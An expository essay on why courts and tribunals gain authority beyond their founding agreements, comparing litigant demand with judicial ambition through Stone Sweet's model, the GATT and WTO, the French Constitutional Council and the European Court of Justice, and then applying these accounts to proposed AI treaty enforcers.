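# Litigant Demand and Adjudicator Ambition as Sources of Expanding Authority, and What They Imply for AI Enforcers

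## Disputes, gaps and two explanations of growing authority

People who make an agreement often disagree later about what they agreed to. They can try to resolve the dispute themselves or hand it to a third party who decides it and gives reasons. Political scientists call the second option triadic dispute resolution. The third party, here called the adjudicator, may be a judge, an arbitrator, a standing tribunal or, in some recent proposals, an AI system.

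Adjudicators often end up with more authority than the agreement that created them gave them. The best-known example is the European Court of Justice, the court of what is now the European Union. Six states signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 to build a common market, and the court's job was to settle disputes about the treaty. In *Nature or Nurture?*, a comparison of two regional courts, Alter and Helfer (2010) describe how decades of rulings turned the treaty into a de facto constitution.

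Litigant demand and adjudicator ambition are competing explanations for why adjudicators gain authority. In the first, private parties, lawyers, agencies and governments keep bringing cases that the text does not resolve, and every answer adds to the rules. In the second, adjudicators prefer rulings that serve their own power, income, standing or policy aims. Most scholars combine the two, but if the adjudicator is a machine with no career to advance, litigant demand could expand its authority without ambition.

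### Why agreements leave gaps

Suppose several states sign an AI treaty with this clause: "No party shall operate a large computing cluster outside a monitored facility." A year later, a company trains a single model on twelve top-end AI chips in one city and twelve in another, exchanging updates between the sites overnight. The clause doesn't specify whether the chips count as one large cluster or two small ones.

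The obvious remedy is to define "large". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this with a limit that applies to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

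The two sites in this case are in different cities and hold 24 chips between them, well over the limit. If the link between them carries 10 gigabits per second, whether the company is covered depends on the last phrase. A broad reading covers the company but makes the bandwidth figure close to pointless, since any link that serves joint work would qualify. A narrow reading permits the distributed training that the drafters, according to their own commentary, set the limit low to make difficult. Both readings are reasonable, and the chip count and bandwidth don't settle which is right.

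Another round of drafting would fix this case but leave the next one open. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000) argue in *Legalized Dispute Resolution* that states set up tribunals under conditions of complexity and uncertainty, which make any contract between them incomplete. Some gaps are also deliberate. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip to a later annex, concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and let a technical body elaborate the list of dangerous activities once the treaty is running. They keep some definitions loose because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent another method just outside its wording. Loose definitions make such evasion harder, but they leave more for interpreters to decide. Governments know this, and Alter and Helfer count the need for interpretation among the main reasons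 governments appoint adjudicators.

### Filling a gap and adding a duty

If a tribunal rules that the two sites form one cluster, it is gap-filling, which means deciding a question that the text left open. Expansive interpretation, by contrast, occurs on Alter and Helfer's definition when a court finds an obligation or constraint that neither the treaty's text nor its drafters' intentions support, and that reduces states' discretion. A ruling that every state must obtain the tribunal's approval before anyone connects two computing sites would qualify, because the clause does not require such approval and the negotiators did not have it in mind.

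A tally of rulings against governments is a poor guide to how far a tribunal has stretched its treaty. A tribunal can clear the company's home state and, in the same judgment, announce that states must from now on report every link between sites, which leaves all of them, including the winner, with less freedom. It can also condemn a state for hiding 500 chips in an unmonitored warehouse without adding anything to the law.

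The definition's weakness is its appeal to the drafters' intentions. Delegations may sign a treaty for different reasons, and sometimes only a vague phrase makes agreement possible. A court that interprets a clause in light of the treaty's purpose will claim to follow the drafters, and the losing government will deny it. The definition also applies to one ruling at a time, so it can miss gradual expansion. A tribunal might hold that nightly updates make two sites one cluster, then that weekly updates do, then that a shared dataset does, with each ruling a small and defensible step from the last. Even if no single ruling looks expansive, the drafters might not recognise the result.

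A heavy workload also doesn't show that a court is expanding its authority. Alter and Helfer use the phrase "active but not activist" for courts like the Andean Tribunal of Justice, which five South American states modelled on the European court. By the end of 2009, the tribunal had issued nearly 2,000 decisions but had mostly avoided restricting its member states' discretion.

### Three measures of authority

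Signing a treaty gives a court legal powers but no influence. Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016), in *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, point out that a properly constituted court may receive no cases while violations are widespread, or may issue rulings that everybody ignores. Three measures are therefore worth separating: how many questions a body settles, how far people beyond the parties follow its rulings, and whether it can act without being asked.

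Caseload is easy to count, but a body can answer thousands of questions in one small part of its mandate. It is harder to measure how widely people follow its rulings, and Alter and colleagues offer a scale for this. A court has narrow authority when only the parties to a case act on its ruling. Its authority is intermediate when others in a similar position also act on it, as do the officials who would have to apply the rule. It is extensive when industries, bar associations, campaign groups and legal scholars do so too. At every level, people must both acknowledge the ruling as binding and take some real step towards giving it effect, whatever their motives.

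A court can reach one of these levels without reaching the ones below it. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom over prisoners' right to vote, the British government refused to comply, while Ireland, which was not a party, changed its own law. Authority also varies by audience. The East African Court of Justice has none among the traders it was meant to serve, who see plenty of violations of regional trade rules but do not sue, yet it has begun to matter in human rights. Authority can also shrink, as it has for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in Venezuela.

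Courts mostly lack the power to start cases. Keohane and colleagues call them "passive" organs of government because they cannot take up a dispute that nobody has brought to them. Prosecutors and treaty secretariats can often open an investigation on their own initiative, but someone else then has to decide the case. A court may therefore have a full docket without being able to start any case itself, while governments may ignore much of what an active secretariat starts.

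### The case for demand

On the demand account, authority can grow even when the adjudicator is modest. The political scientist Alec Stone Sweet gives the strongest version in *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* (1999), where he calls the disputes that parties hand over the "fuel" of the whole process. If the parties always settle matters themselves, or if one of them can always impose a solution, no authority develops.

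Once they do hand a dispute over, the adjudicator has to justify the outcome to the loser, and that justification applies more widely than the verdict. The verdict binds only the company that lost, but a reason such as "sites that train one model together count as one cluster" tells every other company what to expect. Through precedent, the practice of deciding like cases alike, the reason becomes a rule for companies that had no part in the dispute. They plan around it and find situations it doesn't clearly cover, such as sites that share data but not updates, or two firms that own one site each. These situations lead to new disputes, a pattern Keohane and colleagues describe as "cases breed cases".

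Stone Sweet attaches two conditions. The parties must believe they are better off with an adjudicator than without one, and the adjudicator must understand that her rulings carry weight in later cases. If both conditions hold, he thinks her authority inevitably grows. Her one interest of her own is to keep settling disputes without losing her reputation for neutrality. But that is an interest in being able to do the job, and it leads her to compromise at least as often as to rule boldly.

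### The case for ambition

A tribunal chooses whether to fill a gap. It can decide the two-city case on the narrowest available ground, leave the crucial question to national courts, or use the case to announce a doctrine. Litigants may press for the doctrine, but only the tribunal can adopt it. Their demand therefore explains why the tribunal had the opportunity, but not why it chose as it did.

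The ambition account explains the choice by what adjudicators want. Alter and Helfer, who think the account is overrated, report that most theories of international courts start from the assumption that judges naturally seek power and that only a lack of opportunity or a fear of punishment holds them back. Some of these theories focus on opportunity. For instance, the legal scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo argue that a court that needs both states' consent to hear a dispute will write rulings that governments can accept, while a court that private parties can approach directly has less reason to. Other theories focus on punishment and expect judges to be bolder where their terms are long and treaties are hard to amend.

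Adjudicator ambition can also explain litigant demand. Keohane and colleagues observe that independent courts have every incentive to recruit litigants from the large pool of private parties. If a court attracts cases by ruling generously for the people who bring them, its full docket results from its own ambition. This is the main difficulty in telling the two explanations apart, and a correlation between caseload and authority does not resolve it.

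Ambition also covers two different motives, self-interest and a view about what the agreement is for. Self-interest is about the adjudicator's own pay, reappointment, prestige or larger role. A judge who would take a pay cut to see the common market completed, for example, is ambitious but has very little self-interest.

### Where the predictions differ

On the demand account, a court's authority stops growing when few cases arrive, whatever its judges want. Stone Sweet (2010), in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance*, makes a caseload the first necessary condition for judges to gain influence. On the ambition account, judges with few cases should look for more work by loosening the rules on who may sue, or make the most of the cases they get.

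The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. Keohane and colleagues report that 75 percent of the relevant states accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in 1945 and 31 percent in 1995. France withdrew its acceptance after Australia and New Zealand sued over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States withdrew during Nicaragua's suit against it. The court did not build up a large body of binding law, which fits the demand account but hardly refutes the ambition account, since an ambitious court also needs cases. By 1999, however, the docket had reached a record nineteen cases. Boundary disputes in which both sides wanted an answer supplied a steady stream, as the demand account would predict. But Keohane and colleagues also suggest that the court's willingness to find against the United States may have raised its standing with developing countries and so brought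 in more cases. If so, the court created some of the demand itself by ruling boldly.

A change in judges' rewards ought to give a cleaner test. Suppose the members of a treaty start paying arbitrators by the case, or shorten judges' terms and make reappointment uncertain. If the caseload stays the same, rulings should shift if ambition drives them but change little if demand does. But litigants watch the rewards too. Arbitrators who earn more from a longer docket may become more generous to claimants, which leads more claimants to file, so the caseload changes along with the incentive. Alter and Helfer found no evidence that governments' means of punishing judges predict when courts expand their authority, but the two courts they compared faced nearly identical means, so the comparison could hardly have revealed such an effect.

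Comparing two courts in different regions, with the same jurisdiction and much the same rules on appointment and amendment, could reveal the effect of setting. If judges everywhere are equally ambitious, and design alone determines their opportunities and fears, the two courts should behave alike. On the demand account, they should differ to the extent that their cases differ. Neither account readily explains why, when both courts receive plenty of requests for broad readings, only one grants them. Alter and Helfer think this happened in Europe and the Andes, and they add another factor, the compliance constituency, meaning officials, judges, agencies or groups inside a state who want a court's rulings obeyed and press for it. They conclude that ambition may be necessary for expansion but is not sufficient. Compliance constituencies fit either account, because organised supporters are a form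 of demand and also make it safer for an ambitious judge to be bold.

### AI enforcers

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the parties to an agreement empower to monitor compliance, decide disputes about its terms and apply the consequences. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a proposal for governance built on blockchain technology, sketches one. For example, bots would watch a territory from which armies had promised to withdraw. The treaty "might be programmed to abide by the judgement of the bot", and a smart contract, a program that carries out terms automatically, would act on any report of abuse. The proposal relies on the parties to write treaties with terms the bots can handle. The two-city case shows that this is difficult, because nobody finds out which terms are unclear until a case arrives. The bot would therefore be filling gaps from its first hard dispute onwards.

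How much this matters depends on the enforcer's zone of discretion, which is its powers less the means others have to restrain or reverse it. Scher and colleagues keep the zone small by giving the United States and China a veto each over the decisions of their technical body. The zone was larger in Europe. Only a unanimous vote of the member states could revise the Treaty of Rome, and Stone Sweet argues that this effectively protected the court's readings of it from reversal. If sixty states shared an AI enforcer under the same voting rule, any reading that suited one of them would be safe from reversal, and most readings would be too minor to fight over anyway. The enforcer could gain wide power without anyone having planned it. Something similar happened in Europe, where much of the court's later influence rested on a clause that let national courts send it questions. Keohane and colleagues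 describe the clause as an incidental provision suggested by a low-level German customs official.

An AI enforcer would also combine roles that most treaties separate. Since it monitors as well as judges, it need not wait for a complaint, which weakens the only check the demand account relies on. But it might have no salary, no term of office and no reputation to build. If self-interest is what widens authority, the system's authority should stay roughly where the parties set it, but if demand is enough, it should grow for as long as people keep asking the system to decide. The system would probably still need some idea of the treaty's purpose, because it could not decide the two-city case without one.

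## How repeated disputes build authority: Stone Sweet's model

Stone Sweet's 1999 model is the most fully developed argument that demand is enough to build authority. It traces how a single dispute can grow into a system of government through a circular process. People make a bargain under existing rules, then disagree and take the dispute to a third party. She has to decide it without losing their trust, and the reasons she gives become rules for the next bargain. Stone Sweet leaves out coercion to see how much authority can arise from rules and consent alone, though he admits that the omission does "some violence to reality".

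### From a bargain to a third party

Suppose a dairy agrees to supply a hotel chain with milk "every morning". The two firms can make this bargain only because some rules already exist, even if these are just a common language and the expectation that people keep their promises. Those rules also prevent many disputes, and they help settle others by giving both sides standards to argue from that neither invented for the dispute.

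For a month, the dairy delivers the milk at half past eleven. It considers that morning, but the hotel, which serves breakfast at seven, does not. Disputes can also arise because the bargain has become less valuable to one side, or because one side sees a profit in breaking it. The firms may settle the matter themselves. They will turn to a third party if each thinks this cheaper or more promising than ending the contract or trying to force the other to give in. Either could lose, but the risk matters less the longer they expect to deal with each other, since over many disputes each can expect to win some and still profit from the relationship.

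Suppose the two firms choose a retired merchant to settle their dispute. They trust her because she favours neither of them, yet each hopes she will rule in its favour. Once she rules for one firm, the other faces two opponents instead of one. Stone Sweet (2011), in *Arbitration and Judicialization*, calls this the "2-against-1 problem". The merchant can respond by basing her decision on rules that both firms already accept, which gives the loser less reason to think her biased. She can also estimate beforehand what each firm will tolerate.

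### What each side will accept

The hotel claims $100,000 for the month, so the possible awards lie on a line from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars. The dairy wants 0 but would pay up to 60. The hotel wants 100 but would accept as little as 40. Both will therefore obey any award from 40 to 60, and an award of 50 lets each claim a partial win.

These limits are the merchant's estimates, and she may be wrong. If the dairy will really pay no more than 45, it won't pay an award of 50. If her estimates are right, any award from 40 to 60 will get compliance, and her choice within that range depends on her own preferences or the law. For example, she can award 60 if she sympathises with hotels, or 40 if she sympathises with dairies.

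Now suppose the dairy is close to bankruptcy and will pay at most 30, while the hotel has lost a large client over the breakfasts and will accept no less than 70. Stone Sweet calls disputes like this "hard cases", because no award satisfies both sides.

| Award | Dairy pays up to 60, hotel takes 40 or more | Dairy pays up to 30, hotel takes 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hotel refuses | Hotel refuses |
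| 50 | Both obey | Both refuse |
| 80 | Dairy refuses | Dairy refuses |

Splitting the difference, which was the safest choice before, now alienates both firms. The merchant can try to mediate to create a range both firms would accept. She might propose a longer contract at a lower price to bring the dairy up to 55 and the hotel down to 45. If she rules without such a range, her legitimacy depends even more on how persuasive her reasons are. Hard cases should therefore add the most to the law, because they require the fullest reasons.

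### How reasons become rules

Suppose the merchant awards 50 and explains that "morning", in a contract with a hotel, means before breakfast. Every supplier in town can now follow her explanation, but it also creates a new problem for her. Nobody could have known exactly what "morning" meant when the milk was late, because she made the rule afterwards and applied it to the dairy. Stone Sweet thinks adjudicators can ease this problem but never remove it. They present the rule as a by-product of deciding the case, and they commit themselves to following precedent, at first to show restraint.

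After their first dispute, the firms have a ruling to guide them, where before they had only a vague word. Hotels write "before breakfast" into new contracts, suppliers change their routes, and a florist asks a lawyer whether the merchant would apply the same rule to flowers. People start to argue about the merchant's wording as well as their own, such as whether breakfast begins when the kitchen opens or when the first guest sits down. Some also have a new reason to bring a case. Stone Sweet pointed out in 2010 that a lawsuit can be a contest over both who wins and what the rule will be from then on. A hotel chain with two hundred suppliers might care far more about the definition of "morning" than about $50,000.

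From here the process can sustain itself. Reliable settlement makes it easier to deal with strangers, more dealings produce more disputes, and each ruling adds detail that people must take into account. In the 2010 version, two feedback loops drive this growth. One links making agreements with settling disputes. The other links the adjudicator's reasons with later agreements, laws and disputes, and it starts only if she gives reasons and people treat them as precedent. An adjudicator could therefore settle disputes for decades without gaining any say over the rules. She can also rule conservatively, giving each side part of what it wants and citing only rules that nobody questions, which strengthens the existing rules more than it extends them.

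### Consent and compulsion

The merchant's role is consensual because both firms must agree to bring her the dispute. In compulsory dispute resolution, one party can start proceedings against the other's will, as in an ordinary court.

Consensual systems also have penalties, but these are informal. Traders stop dealing with a firm that ignores rulings, and in extreme cases the whole community shuts it out. This can work well among neighbours. Stone Sweet cites Robert Ellickson's 1991 study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who settled quarrels over stray cattle by local custom and refused even to learn the relevant law. When a rancher from Texas moved in and ignored the custom, litigation followed. In such close communities, third parties mostly reinforce old rules. Strangers share fewer customs and need a court more, but somebody still has to organise one.

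A court that can impose penalties can decide more disputes than the merchant could, and decide them more one-sidedly. Suppose the dairy in the hard case stops at 30 because defying the merchant would cost it about 30 in lost business. If a court could add a penalty of 50, the dairy would pay up to 80, and the two sides could settle anywhere from 70 to 80, a range entirely at the hotel's end of the line. Stone Sweet uses no such figures, but he does describe sanctions as a way to counteract conduct that blocks a settlement.

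Precedent can develop even where each case depends on consent. Foreign investors and states take disputes to tribunals at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Each tribunal sits for a single case, and its award binds only the parties. Yet in 2007 the tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh* said it had a "duty" to follow the solutions in a series of consistent earlier cases unless it had compelling grounds not to, citing the expectations of states and investors in general. Stone Sweet sees this as a sign that arbitrators increasingly act for that wider community as well as for the two parties who appointed them.

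### Where the process can stop

The model applies only if there is a caseload and the parties think they are better off with an adjudicator. The adjudicator must also give defensible reasons, and the people who live under the rules must treat those reasons as a guide to what the rules mean.

People can break the circle at any stage. Some prefer the quarrel to a settlement. Stone Sweet's examples are the United States and the Soviet Union in parts of the Cold War, and Irish nationalists and Ulster Unionists. Others want a settlement but cannot find anyone both sides trust, or would rather end the contract. The adjudicator can rule capriciously and give no reasons, the loser can ignore the ruling, and governments can rewrite the agreement or abolish the court. Stone Sweet concedes in a footnote that the kind of perpetual growth in law and authority he describes has not occurred in most political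 systems, past or present.

His claim that authority grows "inexorably" therefore applies only while the conditions hold. But people who keep bringing disputes to an adjudicator and treat her reasons as law have already given her much of the authority the model sets out to explain. Stone Sweet partly accepts this in 2011, when he writes that nobody can take the conditions for granted and that they are part of the process. The model explains what happens after people start to rely on an adjudicator better than it explains why they start.

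### What the adjudicator wants

In the model, the adjudicator's "fundamental interest" is to settle disputes while keeping the process legitimate. This doesn't require her to want power or care which side wins. She does have to understand that her rulings will count as precedent, but she doesn't have to want them to.

This interest may already be a form of ambition, depending on what she is protecting. A reputation for neutrality is a kind of standing, and an adjudicator is ambitious if she shapes her rulings to protect her own standing. Suppose the merchant thinks the right award is 80 but orders 60 because the dairy will pay it. She may be acting in her own interest, to keep her clients, or serving the process, because unpaid awards would leave the town with no way of settling disputes. Nobody could tell which from the award alone. Stone Sweet himself moves between the two motives, since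 his conclusion explains her conduct by "her interest in her own survival".

Even on the selfish reading, this ambition is mild and often makes her more cautious. It also leads her to give reasons, which is how her authority grows, but rules can require reasons too, as ICSID's do for its tribunals. An adjudicator who wanted nothing for herself could therefore still create precedent if she had to explain her decisions, and she would have one less motive for restraint.

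### The trade regime

Stone Sweet tests the model on two systems whose founders tried to keep judges out. One is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that took effect in 1948. Its members soon began sending disputes to panels of three to five people, usually diplomats. A government could refuse to let a panel form, reject proposed panelists or block the panel's report. The table combines his figures for disputes with those for trade among Canada, the European Community, Japan and the United States.

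| Period | Complaints | Panel rulings | Rulings that found a violation | Trade among the four at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 21 | 15 | $15 billion |
| 1960–69 | 7 | 5 | 5 | $44 billion |
| 1970–79 | 32 | 15 | 8 | $234 billion |
| 1980–89 | 115 | 47 | 40 | $592 billion |

The growth after 1970 fits the model well. As trade expanded and new forms of protectionism spread, governments needed clearer rules, but they could change important parts of the treaty only by unanimous consent. The Nixon administration handed American cases to trade lawyers, who filed detailed briefs. Panels gave detailed answers, which the lawyers used to plan the next case. The European Community and Japan resisted this style until the United States and Canada filed a large number of complaints against them. The average report grew from 7 pages before 1970 to 48 after 1985, and panels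 increasingly cited earlier rulings, although governments refused to recognise them formally as precedent.

Some governments even benefited from losing disputes. In 1988 the United States challenged the European Community's payments to oilseed processors, an expensive programme that France had protected from reform. A panel ruled against the payments, and the Community accepted the ruling over French objections and replaced the programme.

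The 1960s fit the model less well. Trade among the four nearly tripled in dollar terms, yet complaints fell from 53 to 7, so growing trade and a working dispute system were not enough to keep demand up. Precedent may have been missing, since the early panels mediated more than they made law, and governments did not use them to shape the rules before 1970. That explanation would reconcile the 1960s with the model, but it also means that the process restarted for reasons outside the model, including a chronic American trade deficit and a decision in Washington to use lawyers.

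The panels also did things that litigant demand cannot easily explain. By the end of the 1980s they had established that they could answer questions the complainant had not raised, and publish a ruling after the parties had settled, to clarify the rules for others. This suggests that panel members had a view about what the system was for, but it doesn't show that they wanted anything for themselves.

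In the 1980s, panels ruled for complainants in 40 of 47 cases, which does not look like an attempt to compromise between the parties. However, defendants conceded or complainants withdrew in another 68 disputes, so the panels mostly ruled on disputes where compromise had already failed. Between 1980 and 1988, governments complied with 26 of 35 adverse rulings.

Governments responded by strengthening the system. In 1979 they gave panel reports legal force. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, made adjudication compulsory and added a seven-member Appellate Body to hear appeals from panels. Stone Sweet credits the panels' record with making governments comfortable with this step. But he also says that it required the agreement of the most powerful trading states, and that other countries supported it partly because the United States had begun to punish treaty violations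 on its own. Coercion, which his model leaves out, therefore helped to produce the model's most impressive result.

### The French Fifth Republic

France's 1958 constitution created a Constitutional Council to stop parliament from intruding on the executive's powers. The founders did not think of it as a court, and they refused to give it a bill of rights to enforce. Only the president, the prime minister and the heads of the two chambers could ask it to review a law, and only after parliament had adopted the law and before it took effect. Up to 1970 it issued six decisions, all in the prime minister's favour.

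In 1971 the head of the Senate sent the Council a government-sponsored law. The Council struck it down on the basis of a rights text, in effect adding a bill of rights to the constitution. In 1974 parliamentarians amended the constitution to let any sixty deputies or sixty senators refer a law to the Council. The Council decided 9 cases from 1959 to 1973, 46 from 1974 to 1980 and 92 from 1981 to 1987.

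The opposition had reason to use the Council because no other state body outside the majority's control could change a law. Parties of the left and the right both threatened to abolish the Council when in government and relied on it when in opposition. Their odds were good, since 87 of the Council's 162 decisions from 1981 to 1993 went against the text under review.

French politics in the 1980s also illustrates the second turn of the circle. Opposition parties learned they could extract changes to a bill just by threatening to refer it to the Council, and parliament adopted hundreds of amendments in debates that such threats had started. When the Council rejected the left's nationalisation law in 1982, it specified how the state had to compensate shareholders. The government complained, then copied the formula into a new bill, which raised the cost by a quarter.

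Stone Sweet presents this as a process that referrals set in motion, but demand alone does not easily explain the order of events. The Council took its boldest step in 1971, when it had hardly any cases, and referrals rose sharply only afterwards. One referral gave it the opportunity, and law professors and the press were urging it on, but it could have upheld the law, so its members' own views seem to have mattered at the start. Demand better explains how this exceptional kind of ruling became routine, which elected politicians made possible by widening access to the Council.

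### What happened to the Appellate Body

Stone Sweet predicted in 1999 that the WTO would develop a powerful supranational authority and that litigation would rise steadily. In 2011 he placed the Appellate Body among the courts with the widest zones of discretion, because governments could rewrite the treaty only by unanimous agreement. But a single government could block appointments to the body, and the United States did. The body had only one member left in December 2019, too few to hear appeals, and none a year later, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats. The United States refused again, saying that the body had created new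 rights and obligations, of which the United States had listed 56 examples.

Governments still bring cases to the WTO. They filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, including six about American tariff actions, as *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports. But they can no longer be sure that a ruling will take effect. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitration among themselves, but *Appeals after the Appellate Body* reports that appeals in other disputes go into "the void". The United States appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Compulsory adjudication has partly become consensual again, because the loser in such disputes can prevent a final ruling.

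*International court curbing in Geneva* (Pollack 2022) calls the Appellate Body one of the world's most active and independent international courts, and concludes that its many defenders failed to weaken the American campaign against it. Broad demand protects an adjudicator only if the people who want her rulings can outvote or outlast those who don't. Stone Sweet's model allows for such a reversal, but gave little reason to expect one from the government that had done most to start the litigation.

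### The part that legal reasoning plays

Lawyers have a different complaint about this kind of theory. In *Towards a legally plausible theory of judicialization in the European Union*, Bois and Dawson (2023) argue that political scientists often explain rulings by public opinion or judges' interests without ruling out a change in the law. For example, Blauberger and colleagues claim that European judges became less generous about migrants' rights because newspapers had turned against migration. Bois and Dawson point out that the court had already issued a restrictive ruling in 2008, after the deadline for states to implement a new directive on the subject. They also doubt that courts mainly seek more power, since judges have to resolve whatever dispute the parties bring.

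Bois and Dawson mainly criticize three articles from 2018 and 2019, and they treat Stone Sweet as a pioneer who took legal scholarship seriously. Their criticism is still relevant to his calculus. If the merchant believes that the contract entitles the hotel to 80, the calculus predicts that she will move down towards 60 to secure payment. On the lawyers' view, as they describe it, she should award 80, because judges weigh rules against each other rather than the parties' interests.

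The 1999 article gives part of an answer. It argues that reasoning about rules drives the whole process and criticises game theorists for neglecting it, but admits in a footnote that it has no theory of how an adjudicator interprets and makes rules. The model can explain why rulings accumulate but not why they favour one side.

Investment arbitration shows that litigants' demands do not fully determine how adjudicators rule. After Argentina's economic crisis of 2000–02, foreign investors challenged its emergency measures, and five tribunals had to decide whether the measures were "necessary" under the same article of Argentina's treaty with the United States. Stone Sweet reports that two accepted Argentina's defence and three rejected it. Litigants had asked all five to fill the same gap, so the difference must come from the facts of each case, the arbitrators' legal reasoning or what the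 arbitrators wanted.

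## How adjudicators' own motives widen their authority

Among the arbitrators who judged Argentina's emergency measures, one might have hoped that investors would appoint her again, another might have believed that governments need broad discretion in a crisis, and a third might have wanted to finish the case quickly. Scholars have used motives like these to explain how adjudicators behave, but only some of the motives are selfish, and only some lead to wider authority.

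### What judges might want

| Motive | What the judge hopes for | Self-interest? | Likely effect on the court's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Fees, reappointment or a well-paid job afterwards | Yes | Wider if her pay depends on cases |
| Power | A say over more questions | Yes, if she wants it for its own sake | Wider |
| Reputation | Respect from lawyers, scholars or the press | Yes | Depends on whose respect she wants |
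| Ease of work | Shorter hours, fewer dull cases | Yes | Usually narrower |
| Policy preference | Results she thinks good, such as freer trade | No | Depends on the policy |
| Protection of the institution | A court that governments obey and fund | Partly | Often narrower in the short run |
| Fidelity to the treaty's purpose | A treaty that achieves what it was for | No | Wider where the text falls short of the purpose |

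The same ruling can serve several of these motives. A judge who wants to see a common market completed also needs the power to complete it, so an outsider who sees her extend the court's reach can't tell which she wants. One test is whether she would be equally pleased if another court made the same ruling. If so, she wants the market, and if not, she at least partly wants the power. The motive of protecting the institution is similarly hard to classify, because a judge whose court closes loses her job.

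Posner (1993), himself an American federal appeals judge, argues in *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* that these judges, who hold office for life on a fixed salary, want the same things as everybody else. These include leisure, a good reputation and the satisfaction of deciding cases, which he compares to the satisfaction of voting. A love of leisure can shrink a court's authority, because a judge who wants less work has good reason to decide the two-city case on the narrowest ground and leave the rest to somebody else.

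The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth treat policy preference as the main motive. In their attitudinal model, a justice of the US Supreme Court compares the facts of a case with her own ideological values and votes accordingly. She is free to do so because she has her job for life, chooses her own cases and has no court above her. Segal and Spaeth estimated the justices' values from newspaper editorials written around the time of their nomination, and found that the estimates predicted votes on civil liberties well.

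Ideology can't fully explain votes even on the Supreme Court. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a later book that Posner wrote with two colleagues, reports that more than 60 percent of the Court's decisions have dissents, which is hard to explain without ideological division. But more than 30 percent are unanimous, although the justices disagree widely about politics. The book criticises earlier studies for assuming that a vote has no downside for the judge. A judge who would have to write a dissent and annoy her colleagues may decide to join them instead.

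The attitudinal model also predicts how a judge will vote, but not whether her court will gain authority. A justice who dislikes federal regulation may strike it down, which extends the court's power, while one who distrusts judges will leave it alone. Ambition can explain why so many courts have gained authority only if most judges have a motive to expand it, and the obvious candidate is a desire for power.

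### Courts that gain power together

The judicial empowerment thesis, which goes back to the legal scholar Joseph Weiler in 1991 and to Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli in 1993, applies this idea to Europe. It depends on the preliminary reference, a question about the meaning of community law that a national court sends to a regional court before deciding its own case.

Suppose a judge in a small Italian town has to decide whether an importer owes a tax that may breach the Treaty of Rome. Italian law does not let her set aside a statute, and the courts above her think the tax is lawful. But if she refers the question to the European Court of Justice, and it finds that the treaty forbids the tax, she can refuse to apply it, which gives her a power over legislation that she did not have before. The European court gains authority too, because the Italian government can no longer ignore its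 ruling without defying an Italian judge.

Each court therefore has a reason to encourage the other. Stone Sweet summarises Burley and Mattli's version as a loop. Effective European law attracts lawsuits from private parties such as large traders, and these lead to references to the European court. Through the references, the European court and national judges work out how to accommodate and empower one another, which attracts more lawsuits. Ambition motivates the judges, but the loop would stop if litigants no longer brought cases.

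Weiler also thought governments accepted strict enforcement of European law because each could still veto important new legislation. If he was right, the Single European Act of 1986, which extended majority voting, should have put the judges' power at risk. But Stone Sweet points out that governments left the legal system in place and even gave the courts more rules to enforce.

The thesis implies that lower courts should be more eager to make references than supreme courts, which lose influence when junior judges can bypass them. It also assumes that junior judges know enough European law and dare to defy their superiors. In *The Judicial Construction of Europe, from the Bar and the Bench* (Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies), Florian Grisel reports that the political scientist Tommaso Pavone doubts both assumptions and gives much of the credit to lawyers. Grisel replies that lawyers could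 hardly have won the judges over by cajoling alone. He adds that the thesis "cannot be entirely wrong" if the two groups' interests overlapped.

### How far governments can restrain a court

Governments may be able to stop judges from taking power, however much the judges want it. Delegation theory treats governments as principals who appoint a court as their agent. They may want the court to make their promises credible, supply expertise, fill in an incomplete treaty or take the blame for unpopular decisions.

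The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett argued in 1992 that the European court's rulings generally matched the interests of powerful states, especially France and Germany, because those states would otherwise have punished it. He later added that the court also feared governments would ignore it, so it ruled against powerful ones only over unimportant industries. Stone Sweet objects that Garrett illustrated these claims with anecdotes but did not test them.

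Keohane and colleagues describe three ways governments can control a court. They can appoint judges they trust to short terms, give the court a narrow mandate, or limit its money and staff. A judge who will return to a post her government controls also has more to lose from a bold ruling than one who will return to a university.

Stone Sweet combines such considerations in the zone of discretion, which is the difference between two sums:

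zone of discretion = (powers the treaty grants + powers the court's own rulings have added) − (means of constraining the court + means of reversing it)

Nobody can calculate the size of the zone, because a veto over appointments and a right to hear complaints have no common unit. The formula is more useful for showing what would make the zone larger or smaller. Requiring unanimity to reverse a court's rulings, as the rule protecting the European court did, widens the zone without giving the court any new powers. A court can also widen its own zone. If the AI treaty's tribunal rules that its power to interpret the cluster clause includes a power to order inspections, and nobody reverses the ruling, it can order inspections in later cases too.

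Where the zone is very large, Stone Sweet calls the court a trustee instead of an agent. His trustee can annul the acts of the governments that created it and hear cases against them without their consent, and those governments have no practical way to punish it or reverse its rulings. Alter defines a trustee differently, as a body whose members are chosen for their professional expertise, use their own best judgement and decide on behalf of a beneficiary. Stone Sweet objects that this describes most agents, because governments usually delegate to obtain expertise.

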